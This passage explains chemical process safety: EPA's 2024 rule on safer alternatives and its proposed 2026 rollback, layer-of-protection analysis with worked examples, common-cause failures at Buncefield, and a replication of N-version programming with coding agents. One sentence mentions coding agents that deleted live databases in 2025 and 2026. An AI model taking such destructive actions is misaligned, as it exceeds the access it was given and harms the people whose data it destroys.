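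Contra Costa's yearly reports describe inherently safer changes that companies have made in operating plants. That is evidence that reviews can lead to changes, but whether they lead to fewer accidents is much harder to establish with eight plants. Suppose that each plant had a serious accident every twenty years on average. The county would expect four in a decade. If the law halved the rate, it would expect two, but two or fewer would also occur by chance about one decade in four with no law at all. (The accident rate is invented.)

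### The federal rule of 2024

EPA's Risk Management Program has covered plants with large amounts of dangerous chemicals since the 1990s. In 2024 EPA added a requirement to analyse safer alternatives. It applies to refineries, makers of coal products and chemical manufacturers whose processes fall in the program's strictest tier, and they have until 10 May 2027 to comply.

According to National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026), all these companies must look for safer technology. Some must also assess whether inherently safer design is practicable, and put in place at least one practicable passive measure or an equally protective combination of active and procedural measures. Even the strictest version of the duty therefore does not require a company to remove a hazard. For example, a company could conclude that a smaller inventory was impracticable and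 build a better dike instead.

EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal published on 24 February 2026, would withdraw most of this. Companies would no longer have to do the analysis for existing plants. They would do it only for newly designed and built processes in the strictest tier, but in every industry, not just those now covered.

EPA argues that the analysis is most useful while engineers are still designing a process, and that nobody has shown that the 2024 requirements would reduce accidents. *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports EPA figures showing that reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, before the new duties applied. The Office of Management and Budget lists expected savings of roughly $235 million to $242 million a year for the whole proposal, which also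 cuts back duties such as independent audits.

Industry groups add that changing a working plant can be prohibitively expensive, and that publishing details about chemicals could help attackers. Oklahoma's attorney general, Gentner Drummond, called the 2024 rule "an egregious overreach" and hostile to oil and gas (Bennett-Steele, 2026, *Drummond praises EPA proposal to roll back Biden-era rule*). The legal nonprofit Earthjustice responded that the government was putting the chemical industry ahead of safety. According to its *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, more than 175 million Americans, including one in three schoolchildren, live under the threat of a chemical disaster. That figure counts people who might be exposed, so it measures hazard rather than risk.

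The argument about timing is partly right. Lawrence also notes that companies can rarely change a chemical route once they have built a plant. But stocks are easier to change than reactions. Union Carbide and others cut theirs in working plants after Bhopal, Bayer did so at Institute, and Contra Costa's reports record changes at running plants. A rule limited to new processes would leave out the cheapest kind of improvement.

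The argument about evidence is weaker than it sounds, because no plant has yet had to obey the federal duty to analyse safer alternatives, so data on its effect could not exist. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, EPA first adopted the duty in 2017, with compliance dates in 2021 and 2022, but the next administration repealed it in 2019. The 2024 version has not reached its compliance date either. The fall in accidents shows that plants improved without the duty, but not whether they would have improved more with it or whether the worst possible accident became any smaller.

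EPA received about 31,000 comments before the comment period closed in May 2026. In August, another law firm, Spencer Fane, expected a final rule late in the year and advised companies to keep complying with the existing rules in the meantime (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). The Office of Management and Budget still lists the change at the proposed stage. The 2027 deadline stands unless EPA finalizes the change first.

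### The same order of preference for AI

The European Union's AI Act also puts design first. Article 9 requires developers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that sort job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible. They must then add controls for the remaining risks and give users information and, where appropriate, training. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery.

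Article 9 applies only to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and paying a company's suppliers is not one of them. The coding agents that deleted live databases in 2025 and 2026 would not obviously be covered either. The Act classifies systems by what people use them for, so a program with a great deal of authority but an ordinary purpose can fall outside Article 9.

Machinery designers have long worked in the same order. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, describe the three steps of the standard ISO 12100. A designer first makes the machine inherently safe, for example by giving it a weaker engine so that it cannot hit anyone hard. The designer then adds protective devices, such as a light beam that stops the machine when someone crosses it, and finally adds warnings.

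Adler and Klaes doubt that the first step can do much for autonomous machines. A robot arm that always moves slowly is safe but not very useful. Engineers would rather slow it only when a person is near, but then safety depends on software that recognizes people, and machine-learned classifiers commonly get between one in ten and one in a thousand cases wrong. The objection is weaker for office software. The invoice program works just as well with £50,000 in its account as with £2 million, as long as the weekly bills stay below £50,000.

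They propose replacing fixed tables of required measures with an assurance case, a written argument that a system is safe, including its evidence and assumptions so that an auditor can check them. If an infrared camera detects workers, for example, the case has to include the assumption that their clothing lets enough body heat through. For the invoice program, one assumption would be that its login cannot raise the limit on its own account, which an auditor could test by trying to raise it.

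There is no generally accepted score for how much authority an AI component holds. Parkinson and colleagues' example weights for permissions, 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, could be a starting point, although they meant them for a budget. Adding the weights up would repeat the problems of the chemical indices. An agent that can read ten databases would score 10, while one that can administer a single database, and so delete it, would score 9. Raising the weight for administering to 27 would reverse the order, and the arithmetic gives no reason to choose one weight over the other. A sum would also miss the danger of combining access to private data with the ability to send it out, much as Lawrence's index misses the medium-sized reactor at medium pressure.

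Some designs can be compared without weights. An invoice program with a £50,000 account has less authority over money than the same program with the company's main bank login, and no more authority of any other kind, so it scores better under any sensible system. Choosing between a program that can read every customer record and one that can spend £50,000 depends on the weights, so the company has to decide which loss would be worse.

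## Layer-of-protection analysis step by step

A plant that scores well on inherent safety can still lack safeguards it needs against its remaining hazards. Many chemical companies check for this with layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA). An analyst takes one possible accident, estimates how often something sets it off, and works out how far each independent safeguard lowers that frequency. If the resulting frequency is higher than the company will tolerate, the plant needs another safeguard, a more reliable one, or a design in which the accident cannot happen.

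Several companies developed the method for their own use in the 1990s. Some wanted an argument against early standards that required an automatic shutdown of a fixed quality for every serious accident, regardless of how many other safeguards a plant already had. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of AIChE, published the textbook in 2001. Its principal authors, William Bridges and Art Dowell, have since written several papers on how companies misuse the method. In the latest, *Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) guess that engineers have carried out several million analyses.

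### One cause and one consequence

Before the analysis starts, a team has usually gone through the plant's drawings section by section and listed what could go wrong. The analyst takes one item from that list and pairs a single cause with a single consequence. If the item is as vague as "too much pressure in the column," the analyst might rewrite it as "the cooling control fails, the column bursts and somebody dies." The analyst needs this detail to determine which safeguards could interrupt the sequence and how bad the outcome would be.

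The consequence determines the tolerable frequency. Kenexis, a safety engineering company, uses these values in its training course *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)*:

| Consequence | Tolerable frequency |
|---|---|
| Several deaths | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |
| One death | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| Severe injury | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Injury that keeps someone off work | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Injury that needs first aid | 1 in 100 a year |

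Companies choose their own figures, and some misapply HSE's guidance when they do. Beedle (2020), in *Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA*, draws on 20 years of leading and auditing these studies. He writes that companies very often pick 1 in 1,000,000 for an accident that could kill one worker, because HSE describes that level as "broadly acceptable". But HSE's figure is for one worker's total risk from everything on the site, so a company that applies it to each accident separately sets a far stricter standard than HSE meant.

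The cause is called the initiating event, and the analyst estimates how many times a year it happens. Kenexis uses 0.1 a year, or once in ten years, for the failure of a pump or an ordinary control loop (a sensor, a controller and a valve that together keep one reading steady). For a human error, the analyst multiplies the chance of making it by the number of opportunities each year. In an example from *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020), operators connect a ship to the wrong storage tank once in 200 attempts. With 50 deliveries a year, the error rate is 0.005 × 50 = 0.25 a year, or one error every four years.

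The figure for control loops is partly a convention. Under IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industry, a company cannot claim that ordinary control equipment fails dangerously less often than once every 100,000 hours, or about 0.09 times a year. A plant with a much better record still has to use roughly 0.1 failures a year.

### Which safeguards count

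The calculation includes only safeguards that qualify as independent protection layers. CCPS defines such a layer as a device, system or action that can stop the accident no matter what started it or what any other layer does. After the Buncefield explosion, British companies and regulators wrote joint guidance, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), under which a layer must be independent, effective and auditable.

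An effective layer can stop the accident on its own. A relief valve has to be large enough for the full flow of vapour. An operator needs a working alarm, a written response and, by Kenexis's rule, about 20 minutes before the danger arrives. A dike around a tank can count as a layer for cold petrol, but Bridges and colleagues don't count it for a flammable liquid above its boiling point, because much of the liquid would escape as vapour. An evacuation alarm counts as a layer only if something detects the leak and sets off the alarm in time.

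Layers must also be independent, which excludes more candidates. An alarm that reads the same sensor as a failed control loop will probably fail too. Bridges and colleagues also count each work group only once per accident, so a shift of operators is one layer however many people and alarms it has. It is wrong to simply multiply the failure probabilities of layers that share a part or a person, because those layers can fail together.

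A layer is auditable if somebody can test it and keep records that support the number the analyst gives it. Training and maintenance are not separate layers. They help determine how reliable the operator or valve is, so counting them separately would count the same benefit twice.

The number for each layer is its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it does not work when the plant needs it. Many devices break without anyone noticing until the next test. For these, Bridges and colleagues use

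PFD = λ × T / 2

where λ is the number of failures a year and T is the time between tests in years. On average the device breaks halfway between two tests and stays broken for the remaining half. A relief valve that sticks once in 50 years, and that a crew tests every year, has a PFD of 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01. If the crew tested it every two years, the PFD would double.

Standards sort automatic shutdown functions into safety integrity levels, or SILs, by their PFD. SIL 1 runs from 0.1 to 0.01, and each further level is ten times stricter. Analysts normally credit only the weaker end of a band. Kenexis gives these typical values:

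| Layer | PFD |
|---|---|
| Control loop that played no part in the cause | 0.1 |
| Operator's response to an alarm | 0.1 |
| Two check valves, clean fluid | 0.1 |
| Spring-loaded relief valve, clean fluid | 0.01 |
| Bursting disc, clean fluid | 0.01 |
| Automatic shutdown, SIL 1 | 0.1 |
| Automatic shutdown, SIL 2 | 0.01 |
| Automatic shutdown, SIL 3 | 0.001 |

The PFDs are round numbers for screening. A corrected page that AIChE has issued for the 2001 textbook lists PFDs for relief valves from other publications, which range from 0.1 to 0.00001, and the textbook uses 0.01.

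### An overpressure case

An accident happens only if the initiating event occurs and every layer then fails, so the analyst multiplies:

accident frequency = initiating frequency × PFD1 × PFD2 × ...

Take a distillation column, which boils a mixture with steam at the bottom and condenses the vapour at the top. Suppose that the cooling control fails 0.1 times a year. The vapour stops condensing, the pressure climbs, and if nothing intervenes the column bursts and kills somebody. The plant has two layers against this. An alarm with its own sensor tells the operator to shut off the steam, and the operator fails to do so one time in ten. A relief valve fails one time in a hundred. The frequency is

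0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000 a year. The tolerable frequency for one death is 1 in 100,000, so the plant needs a further tenfold reduction. A separate automatic shutdown that closes the steam valve would provide it if its PFD were 0.1 or lower, which makes it a SIL 1 function. Analysts call this step SIL selection.

Cooling can fail in more than one way. If the cooling-water pump also breaks down 0.1 times a year, and the same two layers apply, it adds another 1 in 10,000 a year. An analyst who treated the two causes on separate sheets would find each one ten times above the tolerable frequency and buy a shutdown with a PFD of 0.1. The column would then burst at 2 in 100,000 a year, twice the tolerable frequency. Chambers writes that a study typically has three to five credible causes and that analysts should add up their frequencies. With both causes on one sheet, the shutdown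 needs a PFD of 0.05. That is still SIL 1, but a shutdown that only just meets SIL 1 would not be enough.

### The valve under the relief valve

Crews often need to remove a relief valve for repair, so many plants have a hand-operated block valve in the same pipe. If someone closes it and forgets to open it again, the relief valve is cut off from the column. Several companies compared their records while a CCPS committee was preparing a 2015 guidebook. The relief valves themselves had PFDs of 0.001 to 0.02, but the chance of finding a block valve wrongly closed was about 0.01 to 0.04, even with a seal and tag meant to keep it open. Together the two could reach 0.06. According to Bridges and colleagues, the committee concluded that analysts must use 0.1 for a relief valve with ordinary block valves. This changes the column considerably:

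| | Relief valve at 0.01 | Relief valve at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling control fails | 0.1 a year | 0.1 a year |
| Operator misses the alarm | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Relief valve fails | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Column bursts | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Tolerable frequency | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| Further reduction needed | Tenfold | Hundredfold |
| Shutdown that would supply it | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |

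Instead of buying a SIL 2 shutdown to close the larger gap, the plant can claim the 0.01 again if independent audits show that workers leave the block valve closed less than 0.5% of the time. It can also fit two relief valves behind a three-way valve that always leaves one path fully open, or install position switches that prevent start-up while a block valve is shut. Any of these would bring the requirement back to SIL 1.

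### A vessel that holds the full pressure

Suppose the column is rated for 5 bar and the steam could push the pressure to 20 bar (both figures are invented). If the company builds the column for 20 bar instead, the cooling will still fail once in ten years, but the resulting pressure cannot burst the column, so the analyst deletes the case. Protection against this cause no longer depends on the operator or the relief valve, and nobody has to test a shutdown every year to keep its assumed failure probability valid.

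The stronger column removes the overpressure scenario, so the analysis drops that scenario instead of giving the column a very small PFD. Corrosion or an outside fire could still burst the column, and those scenarios need their own analysis. Someone also has to check that the pressure limit still holds when the plant changes. If the site later connects the column to hotter steam, the pressure could exceed 20 bar and the overpressure scenario would return.

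### Factors for ignition and for people nearby

Escaping vapour does not always catch fire, and there may be nobody near it when it does. Analysts can allow for this with what CCPS calls conditional modifiers:

frequency of a death = frequency of the release × chance of ignition × chance that someone is there × chance that it kills them

If a company's tolerable frequencies refer to deaths, leaving these factors out overstates the risk. Some companies instead set their limits by the size of the release, and those limits already allow for ignition and the presence of people. An analyst who applies the factors again counts them twice.

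The column example shows how easily an analyst can abuse a factor. If the analyst notes that operators spend less than an hour a day near the column and multiplies by 0.1, the tenfold gap disappears and the result is exactly 1 in 100,000, with no change to the plant. But the alarm may well send an operator to check the column, and then the factor should be 1. Bridges and colleagues also use 1 for the presence of people when a human error started the sequence or the accident would happen during a start-up. They use 1 for ignition when high pressure tears equipment apart, because the broken wiring can supply the spark. They have often seen analysts add factors after the first result came out too high, which they call trying to "cook" the numbers.

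They add that estimates below 1 for the probability that people are present have normally proved wrong in actual catastrophes. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an explosion in an empty area seldom becomes known as a catastrophe, so the famous accidents would mostly involve people even if the estimates were sound. Their better argument is that people gather to deal with problems. They mention an incident at a shift change when two shifts of operators, mechanics, foremen and engineers were present, trying to solve a problem.

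*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* warns that the probability of ignition tends towards 1 as a vapour cloud grows, and that emergency vehicles may ignite the cloud. Some companies had used a probability of 0.3, which came from blowouts at offshore wells. The guidance gives no numbers of its own for most of these factors because people copy published values and ignore the conditions attached to them.

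Analysts misuse the share of time at risk in a similar way. Suppose losing the cooling in an eight-hour batch reaction is dangerous only during two critical hours. With 200 batches a year, those hours make up about 5% of the year. Multiplying the frequency of cooling failure by 0.05 is valid only if someone confirms just before each critical period that the cooling works, because a pump can fail earlier and stay broken unnoticed until then. Some plants run a dummy batch for this check.

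Bridges and colleagues conclude that such factors are best left out. Beedle objects that this distorts a company's priorities. A vessel in a remote corner of a site may hurt nobody when it fails, whereas a worker always stands next to a furnace when lighting it. Without the factors, the two look equally dangerous, and the company may spend its money on the vessel when it should have moved the furnace's control panel. He would keep the factors but apply them last, and reopen the study if they supply more than 20 to 30% of the total reduction. Beedle's argument is persuasive for ranking hazards, but leaving the factors out is safer when an analyst is a factor of ten short of the target and may be tempted to use them to make up the difference.

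### Values that nobody has checked

The most common criticism in the 2026 paper is that analysts pick a probability of failure on demand (PFD) from a list without anyone checking that it holds at their site. A relief valve is more likely to fail in acid or in a fluid that leaves sticky deposits than in clean gas. If a crew finds the same valve compromised every time they remove it, the plant should not use a PFD of 0.01 for it, even if a textbook lists that value.

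Human responses are the least tested. According to Bridges and colleagues, most companies have a programme for inspecting instruments and valves but none for checking whether operators respond correctly to critical alarms. A figure like the 0.1 for the operator in the column case is therefore usually an assumption. A plant could measure it by setting off the alarm without warning, on every shift, and recording how often the operator reaches the steam valve within the 20 minutes. Distinguishing a failure rate of 0.1 from one of 0.2 would take at least several dozen trials.

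Companies also fail to record much of the evidence their plants already produce. Bridges and colleagues count a near miss whenever a test finds a layer broken or a fault reaches the last layer or two. They think companies should record 20 to 100 near misses for every accident with losses, and estimate that the actual number is about 2.

Their last complaint is that companies do too many of these analyses. The originators expected analysts to use LOPA for 1 to 5% of the accidents on a hazard team's list, the ones the team found confusing. Some clients now insist on it for every accident, and on doing it during the team's meetings, which takes time away from looking for accidents nobody has thought of. Overusing LOPA also leads companies to install shutdown systems they do not need. These sometimes trip by mistake, and restarting a plant is dangerous. The paper bases all this on its authors'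 experience consulting for hundreds of clients, not on a count, so it is better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often.

### Fifteen analyses of overfilled tanks

After a petrol tank overflowed at Buncefield and the vapour exploded, operators of British fuel depots sent HSE their studies of the same kind of accident. HSE's report *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) collected the data from 15 of these studies and examined seven in detail.

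The most common fault, which the originators still complain of, was that analysts had copied values from example tables in the standard with little or no justification. Starting frequencies were also inconsistent. The total frequency of all the causes of an overfill was nearly 12 a year in one analysis and about once in 4,000 years in another, a difference of about 50,000 times. Differences between sites, and disagreements about what to include in a cause, are too small to explain that gap. Some analysts had divided an error into several steps, assumed that the steps were independent and multiplied their probabilities together. One analysis contained a cause with a frequency of about once in 300 million years.

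The layers were also often not independent. Many analysts had used the same level gauge or controller in more than one layer. In 11 of the 15 studies, both main layers consisted of an alarm and an operator who responded to it. In five studies, analysts multiplied the PFDs of two layers, 0.19 each, and got 0.036. If both layers depended on the same shift, the analysts should have credited only one, and the tank would overflow about five times as often as they had calculated.

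Several analysts counted low staffing more than once, using it to lower both the probability that someone would be present and the probability that someone would die. In some cases they also included it in the probability of spotting the overflow. One company reduced its estimate tenfold by multiplying by 0.2 for staff training and by 0.5 for its fire alarm and emergency procedures. The reviewers considered neither factor legitimate. Only one of the 15 studies tested how much its conclusion depended on its assumptions, and it varied only one of them.

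These errors did less damage than they could have, because eleven of the studies recommended a new or better shutdown system anyway. Chambers and colleagues thought this a good position, given the state of the calculations. Three studies claimed that the existing safeguards were enough. For one study that recommended nothing further, the reviewers thought that correcting the errors would lead to a requirement of SIL 1 or higher, and the company later decided to install a SIL 2 system. The reviewers worked only from the documents and acknowledged that some of their criticisms may be mistaken. They also found a few values that were too cautious, such as an assumption that a tank gauge failed every two years.

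### How small a number can mean anything

Even in a careful analysis, the factors are uncertain by about ten times in either direction. Bridges and colleagues doubt that the errors cancel when several factors are multiplied, because the same managers look after the valves, the sensors and the training, so a badly run site is likely to do worse than the table's values for all of them.

They use nuclear power to compare calculated frequencies with actual ones. By their account, companies that wanted to build reactors had to show that a meltdown would happen no more than once in 1,000,000 reactor-years, and study after study concluded that this was so. The world's reactors have since run for about 9,000 reactor-years, with eight meltdowns that destroyed the reactor, or roughly one in 1,100. Three of the eight never became public, so outsiders cannot check them, but the other five alone give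 a rate of one in 1,800. The Reactor Safety Study, a large American assessment from 1975, was less optimistic and estimated about 1 in 20,000. The record is only ten to twenty times worse than that estimate.

Bridges and colleagues infer that a calculated risk below 1 in 10,000 a year is "meaningless and not supportable". The column's calculated risk of 1 in 10,000 is already at that limit, and its target of 1 in 100,000 is below it. Nobody could ever confirm from experience that the extra shutdown had brought the column to its target. The calculation is still useful as a consistent rule for deciding how many layers to require against an accident of a given severity, and for comparing two ways of protecting the same column. Bridges and colleagues recommend trusting such comparisons but not the numbers.

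### Gaps that may not exist

Beedle thinks that analysts who follow the rules often find gaps that are not real. His example is a vessel that a pump could overfill and burst. The level control fails 0.1 times a year, and an operator makes a mistake during start-up 0.2 times a year. To meet a target of 1 in 1,000,000, the plant needs an automatic shutdown with a PFD of 0.0083, which only just qualifies as SIL 2.

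He then relaxes the assumptions one at a time. The rules treat two control loops in the same computer as a single safeguard, although a fault that disables just those two is very unlikely if they use separate circuit cards. The rules also assume that a control loop fails 0.1 times a year. For a site with 200 loops, that would mean one dangerous failure every two or three weeks, and he doubts that operators see nearly that many. The pump can raise the pressure to 1.6 times the vessel's design pressure, but vessels built to the American code usually burst at three or four times theirs. With the SIL 2 shutdown in place, the strictest assumptions give one death in 100,000 years and the most relaxed give one in 400 million, a 4,000-fold difference.

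The originators partly agree. In their experience, the industry tends to overestimate risk and buys safety systems it does not need, and they give the same reason about bursting pressures. They also describe an arithmetic error that inflates the result. Suppose a layer with a PFD of 0.01 has to act ten times a year and a crew tests it once a year. Simple multiplication gives 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 accidents a year. But by the formula for the PFD, the layer breaks down only 2 × 0.01 / 1 = 0.02 times a year, and it cannot let through more accidents than it has breakdowns, so the simple result is five times too high.

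The overestimates come mostly from the method's cautious rules, while the underestimates come from analysts who break the rules and from equipment that performs worse than the table assumes, so a single study can contain both. Beedle's relaxed figure doesn't show which error is larger, because his doubts about control loops come from informal questions to the teams he worked with, and nobody can check an estimate of one death in 400 million years. Analysts can also underestimate an accident's consequences rather than its frequency. Bridges and colleagues point out that before Buncefield most analysts would have expected an overflowing petrol tank to cause only a fire inside the dike, and would have dismissed as excessive the safeguards that depots now consider necessary.

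Beedle would keep the rules but have the team look at the plant again before anyone orders a SIL 2 system. In his example, a stronger vessel would remove the problem, but he considers the cost grossly disproportionate. The team could instead fit a different impeller to the feed pump so that it cannot push the pressure beyond 1.5 times the design value. Then the vessel would not burst even if every safeguard failed, and the company would not need the SIL 2 shutdown. A joint might still leak at that pressure, which is a smaller accident with its own cause, consequence and tolerable frequency.

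## Safeguards that fail together

The analysis of the distillation column multiplied 0.1 for the operator by 0.01 for the relief valve. That step assumes that the valve is no more likely to stick on the day the operator misses the alarm than on any other day. The general rule for two safeguards A and B is

chance that both fail = chance that A fails × chance that B fails, given that A has failed

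The last factor equals B's ordinary probability of failure on demand (PFD) only if B is no more likely to fail when A has failed. Two safeguards that each have a PFD of 0.01 fail together once in 10,000 demands if they are independent, and once in 100 if whatever breaks one always breaks the other. When one cause disables several safeguards at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure. According to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, the nuclear industry led work on the problem, starting with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

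### Buncefield, 2005

The Buncefield depot, north of London, received fuel by pipeline and sent most of it out in road tankers. At 18:50 on 10 December 2005, petrol began to flow into Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres. Two separate instruments protected the tank against overfilling. A gauge measured the level, displayed it in the control room and triggered alarms at three heights. A separate switch, set above the highest of these, was meant to sound a final alarm and automatically close the valves on the incoming pipelines.

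The official account is *Buncefield*, by HSE and the Environment Agency, which jointly regulate such sites as the Competent Authority. At 03:05 the gauge reading stopped rising, although the tank kept filling. All three alarms depended on that reading, so none of them sounded. The supervisors normally relied on the alarms to tell them when a tank was nearly full, and nobody noticed. The high-level switch did not respond either. At 05:37 petrol began to spill from the vents in the roof, and a cloud of vapour spread to about 360 metres across.

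At 06:01 somebody pressed the fire alarm, which also started the firefighting water pump. A spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. More than 250,000 litres had escaped by then. The explosion injured over 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. Nobody died, but the industrial estate next door would have been much busier at almost any other time of the week.

### Why the switch did not work

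The high-level switch had a lever that let staff test it without filling the tank. Raising the lever imitated a full tank. Customers could also install the same model to detect low levels, and they tested that version by lowering the lever. Lowering the lever on a high-level switch disabled the switch. A padlock held the lever in its normal, horizontal position.

TAV Engineering, which made the switch, did not explain this to Motherwell Control Systems, the contractor that installed it. Motherwell's staff thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and left it off, so after a test the lever could stay in the disabled position or drop into it. TAV later added a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal. This is the same kind of remedy as the relief valve that fits only one way round.

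The switch failure at Buncefield was systematic, meaning that it was caused by design, specification or maintenance and would recur whenever the same conditions did. The usual formula for the probability of failure on demand (PFD) assumes that a device breaks at random and that the next test finds the fault. At Buncefield the test itself could leave the switch disabled, so testing more often would not have helped.

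### What the two instruments had in common

The Competent Authority traced the stuck gauge and the missing padlock, two faults in different devices, to the way the companies ran the site. Motherwell supplied the switch and also maintained the gauge, which had stuck 14 times since the end of August, about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed the gauge by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and sometimes called Motherwell, which never properly identified the cause. Nobody entered these faults in the defect log, and the operations manager did not know how frequent they were.

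The faults also reinforced each other, because the unreliable gauge and the often-disabled switch each made the site depend more on the other. Managers did not consider the two weaknesses together. By early April 2004 staff knew that the previous switch on Tank 912 was not working, yet the tank stayed in use for almost three months before a new switch arrived. Another busy petrol tank was used without a working switch for at least nine months.

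The operators, who might have formed another layer, were in the same position. The fuel passing through the depot had increased fourfold since the late 1960s. Supervisors worked 12-hour shifts and sometimes 84 hours a week. Their one screen for the tank gauges could fully show only one tank at a time, and on the night of the accident the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of the stack. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in the pipeline feeding the depot rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. Their screen had an emergency stop button, but nobody had ever connected it.

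The retaining walls outside the tanks leaked at their joints and where pipes passed through them. The Competent Authority blamed the same weak management, because staff had seen leaks in one wall before the accident and nobody had found out why. The accident also disabled safeguards. Fuel drained into the lagoon that held water for firefighting, and the lagoon overflowed and flooded the pump house.

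An analyst working from standard tables might have given the alarms and the operator a PFD of 0.1 and the switch 0.01, so that one fault in a thousand would lead to an overflow. With the lever down, the switch's PFD was 1. Audits missed this because the auditors checked that procedures existed, not whether anyone followed them. The courts convicted five companies, which had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*.

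### The beta factor

Common causes also affect devices that staff maintain well. Two identical valves may clog with the same deposit, or a technician may set two sensors wrongly on the same morning. Engineers allow for this by assuming that a fixed share of all failures, written b and called the beta factor, disables both devices at once. If either device alone can stop the accident, the pair has a PFD of

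PFD = ((1 − b) × L × T)² / 3 + b × L × T / 2

where L is the failure rate of one device and T is the time between tests. The first term covers the two devices breaking separately, and the second covers a shared cause. The second term is simply the formula for a single device, applied to the share b of its failures. exida, a safety engineering company, publishes the formula in this form. The version in *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) also includes repair times and faults that a device detects in itself.

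The first term has a 3 in it because the two devices' average chances of being broken do not quite multiply, even when their failures are unrelated. A device that breaks silently is most likely to be broken just before its next test. If a crew tests both devices on the same day, their chances of being broken peak together, so the chance that both are broken averages (L × T)² / 3, not the (L × T)² / 4 given by multiplying the two averages.

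Take two relief valves like the one in the last section, which a crew tests once a year. L × T is 0.02 and each valve has a PFD of 0.01 alone, so simple multiplication gives 0.0001 for the pair. If one failure in ten has a common cause, the formula gives

(0.9 × 0.02)² / 3 + 0.1 × 0.02 / 2 = 0.00011 + 0.001 = 0.0011

The pair therefore fails about eleven times as often as multiplying the two valves' failure probabilities would suggest, and the second valve makes the plant nine times safer instead of a hundred. The table shows how quickly shared causes come to account for most of the pair's failures.

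| Share of failures with a common cause | Separate failures | Shared failures | PFD of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00013 | 0 | 0.00013 |
| 2% | 0.00013 | 0.0002 | 0.00033 |
| 10% | 0.00011 | 0.001 | 0.0011 |
| All | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A third identical valve would hardly help. It would make separate failures of all the valves extremely rare, but a cause that disables all three would still contribute 0.001 to the PFD. Testing the two valves six months apart would help more. If a crew that finds one valve stuck checks the other immediately, a shared fault lasts three months on average instead of six, and the PFD falls to about 0.0006. Two crews on two dates are also less likely to make the same mistake on both valves.

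The result depends heavily on b, which is hard to measure because shared failures are rare. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) derives values for the petroleum industry from operating experience, with checklists for each type of equipment. No beta factor would have predicted Buncefield, where the two devices were of different kinds and both failed because nobody followed up known faults.

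### Programs that make the same mistakes

Two copies of a valve usually stick on different days because they wear at different rates, but two copies of a program do the same thing with the same input, so the beta factor for their errors is 1. In the 1970s computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system runs them all and takes the majority answer. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes.

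Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee explained in 1985 that separately written programs might not fail independently, because some inputs are difficult for everybody. Suppose that 1% of inputs are difficult, that any program gets a difficult input wrong one time in five, and that all programs get the rest right. Each program then fails on 2,000 inputs in a million. If the failures were independent across all inputs, two given programs would fail together on 4 inputs in a million. Instead they fail together on 400, because both fail only on difficult inputs.

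In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. They asked 27 students at two universities to write the same program without talking to each other. The program, based on a NASA specification, checked radar data against 15 mostly geometric conditions to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million random inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. The same team later traced most of the shared failures to a few types of mistake, mainly in particular geometric calculations.

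### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Coding agents have made it easy to produce many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five agent tools running 23 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, and asked for the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. Most of the others did not produce a working program.

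On the million inputs, 27 of the 48 programs made no mistakes and the worst made 10,469. Ron and colleagues calculated from each program's failure rate that about 115 inputs would make two or more programs fail if the failures were unrelated. The actual number was 429. Among the 13 Pascal programs alone, they calculated fewer than 3 such inputs and found 419.

Changing the language or the tool did not prevent this. In 121 of the 210 possible pairs of the 21 faulty programs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of the shared failures came from two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, while the circle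 through all three has a radius of 13, so a program with this mistake would wrongly decide that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 8.

Some failures arose because the specification did not make clear which of two angles to compare with a limit. The two readings give different answers in very close cases. Ron and colleagues counted any difference from their own reference program as a failure, so a program that used the other reading failed in those cases.

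### Why voting still helped

Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs and let each group vote. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a group of three on 131. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. The worst group failed 419 times, and the worst program 10,469 times.

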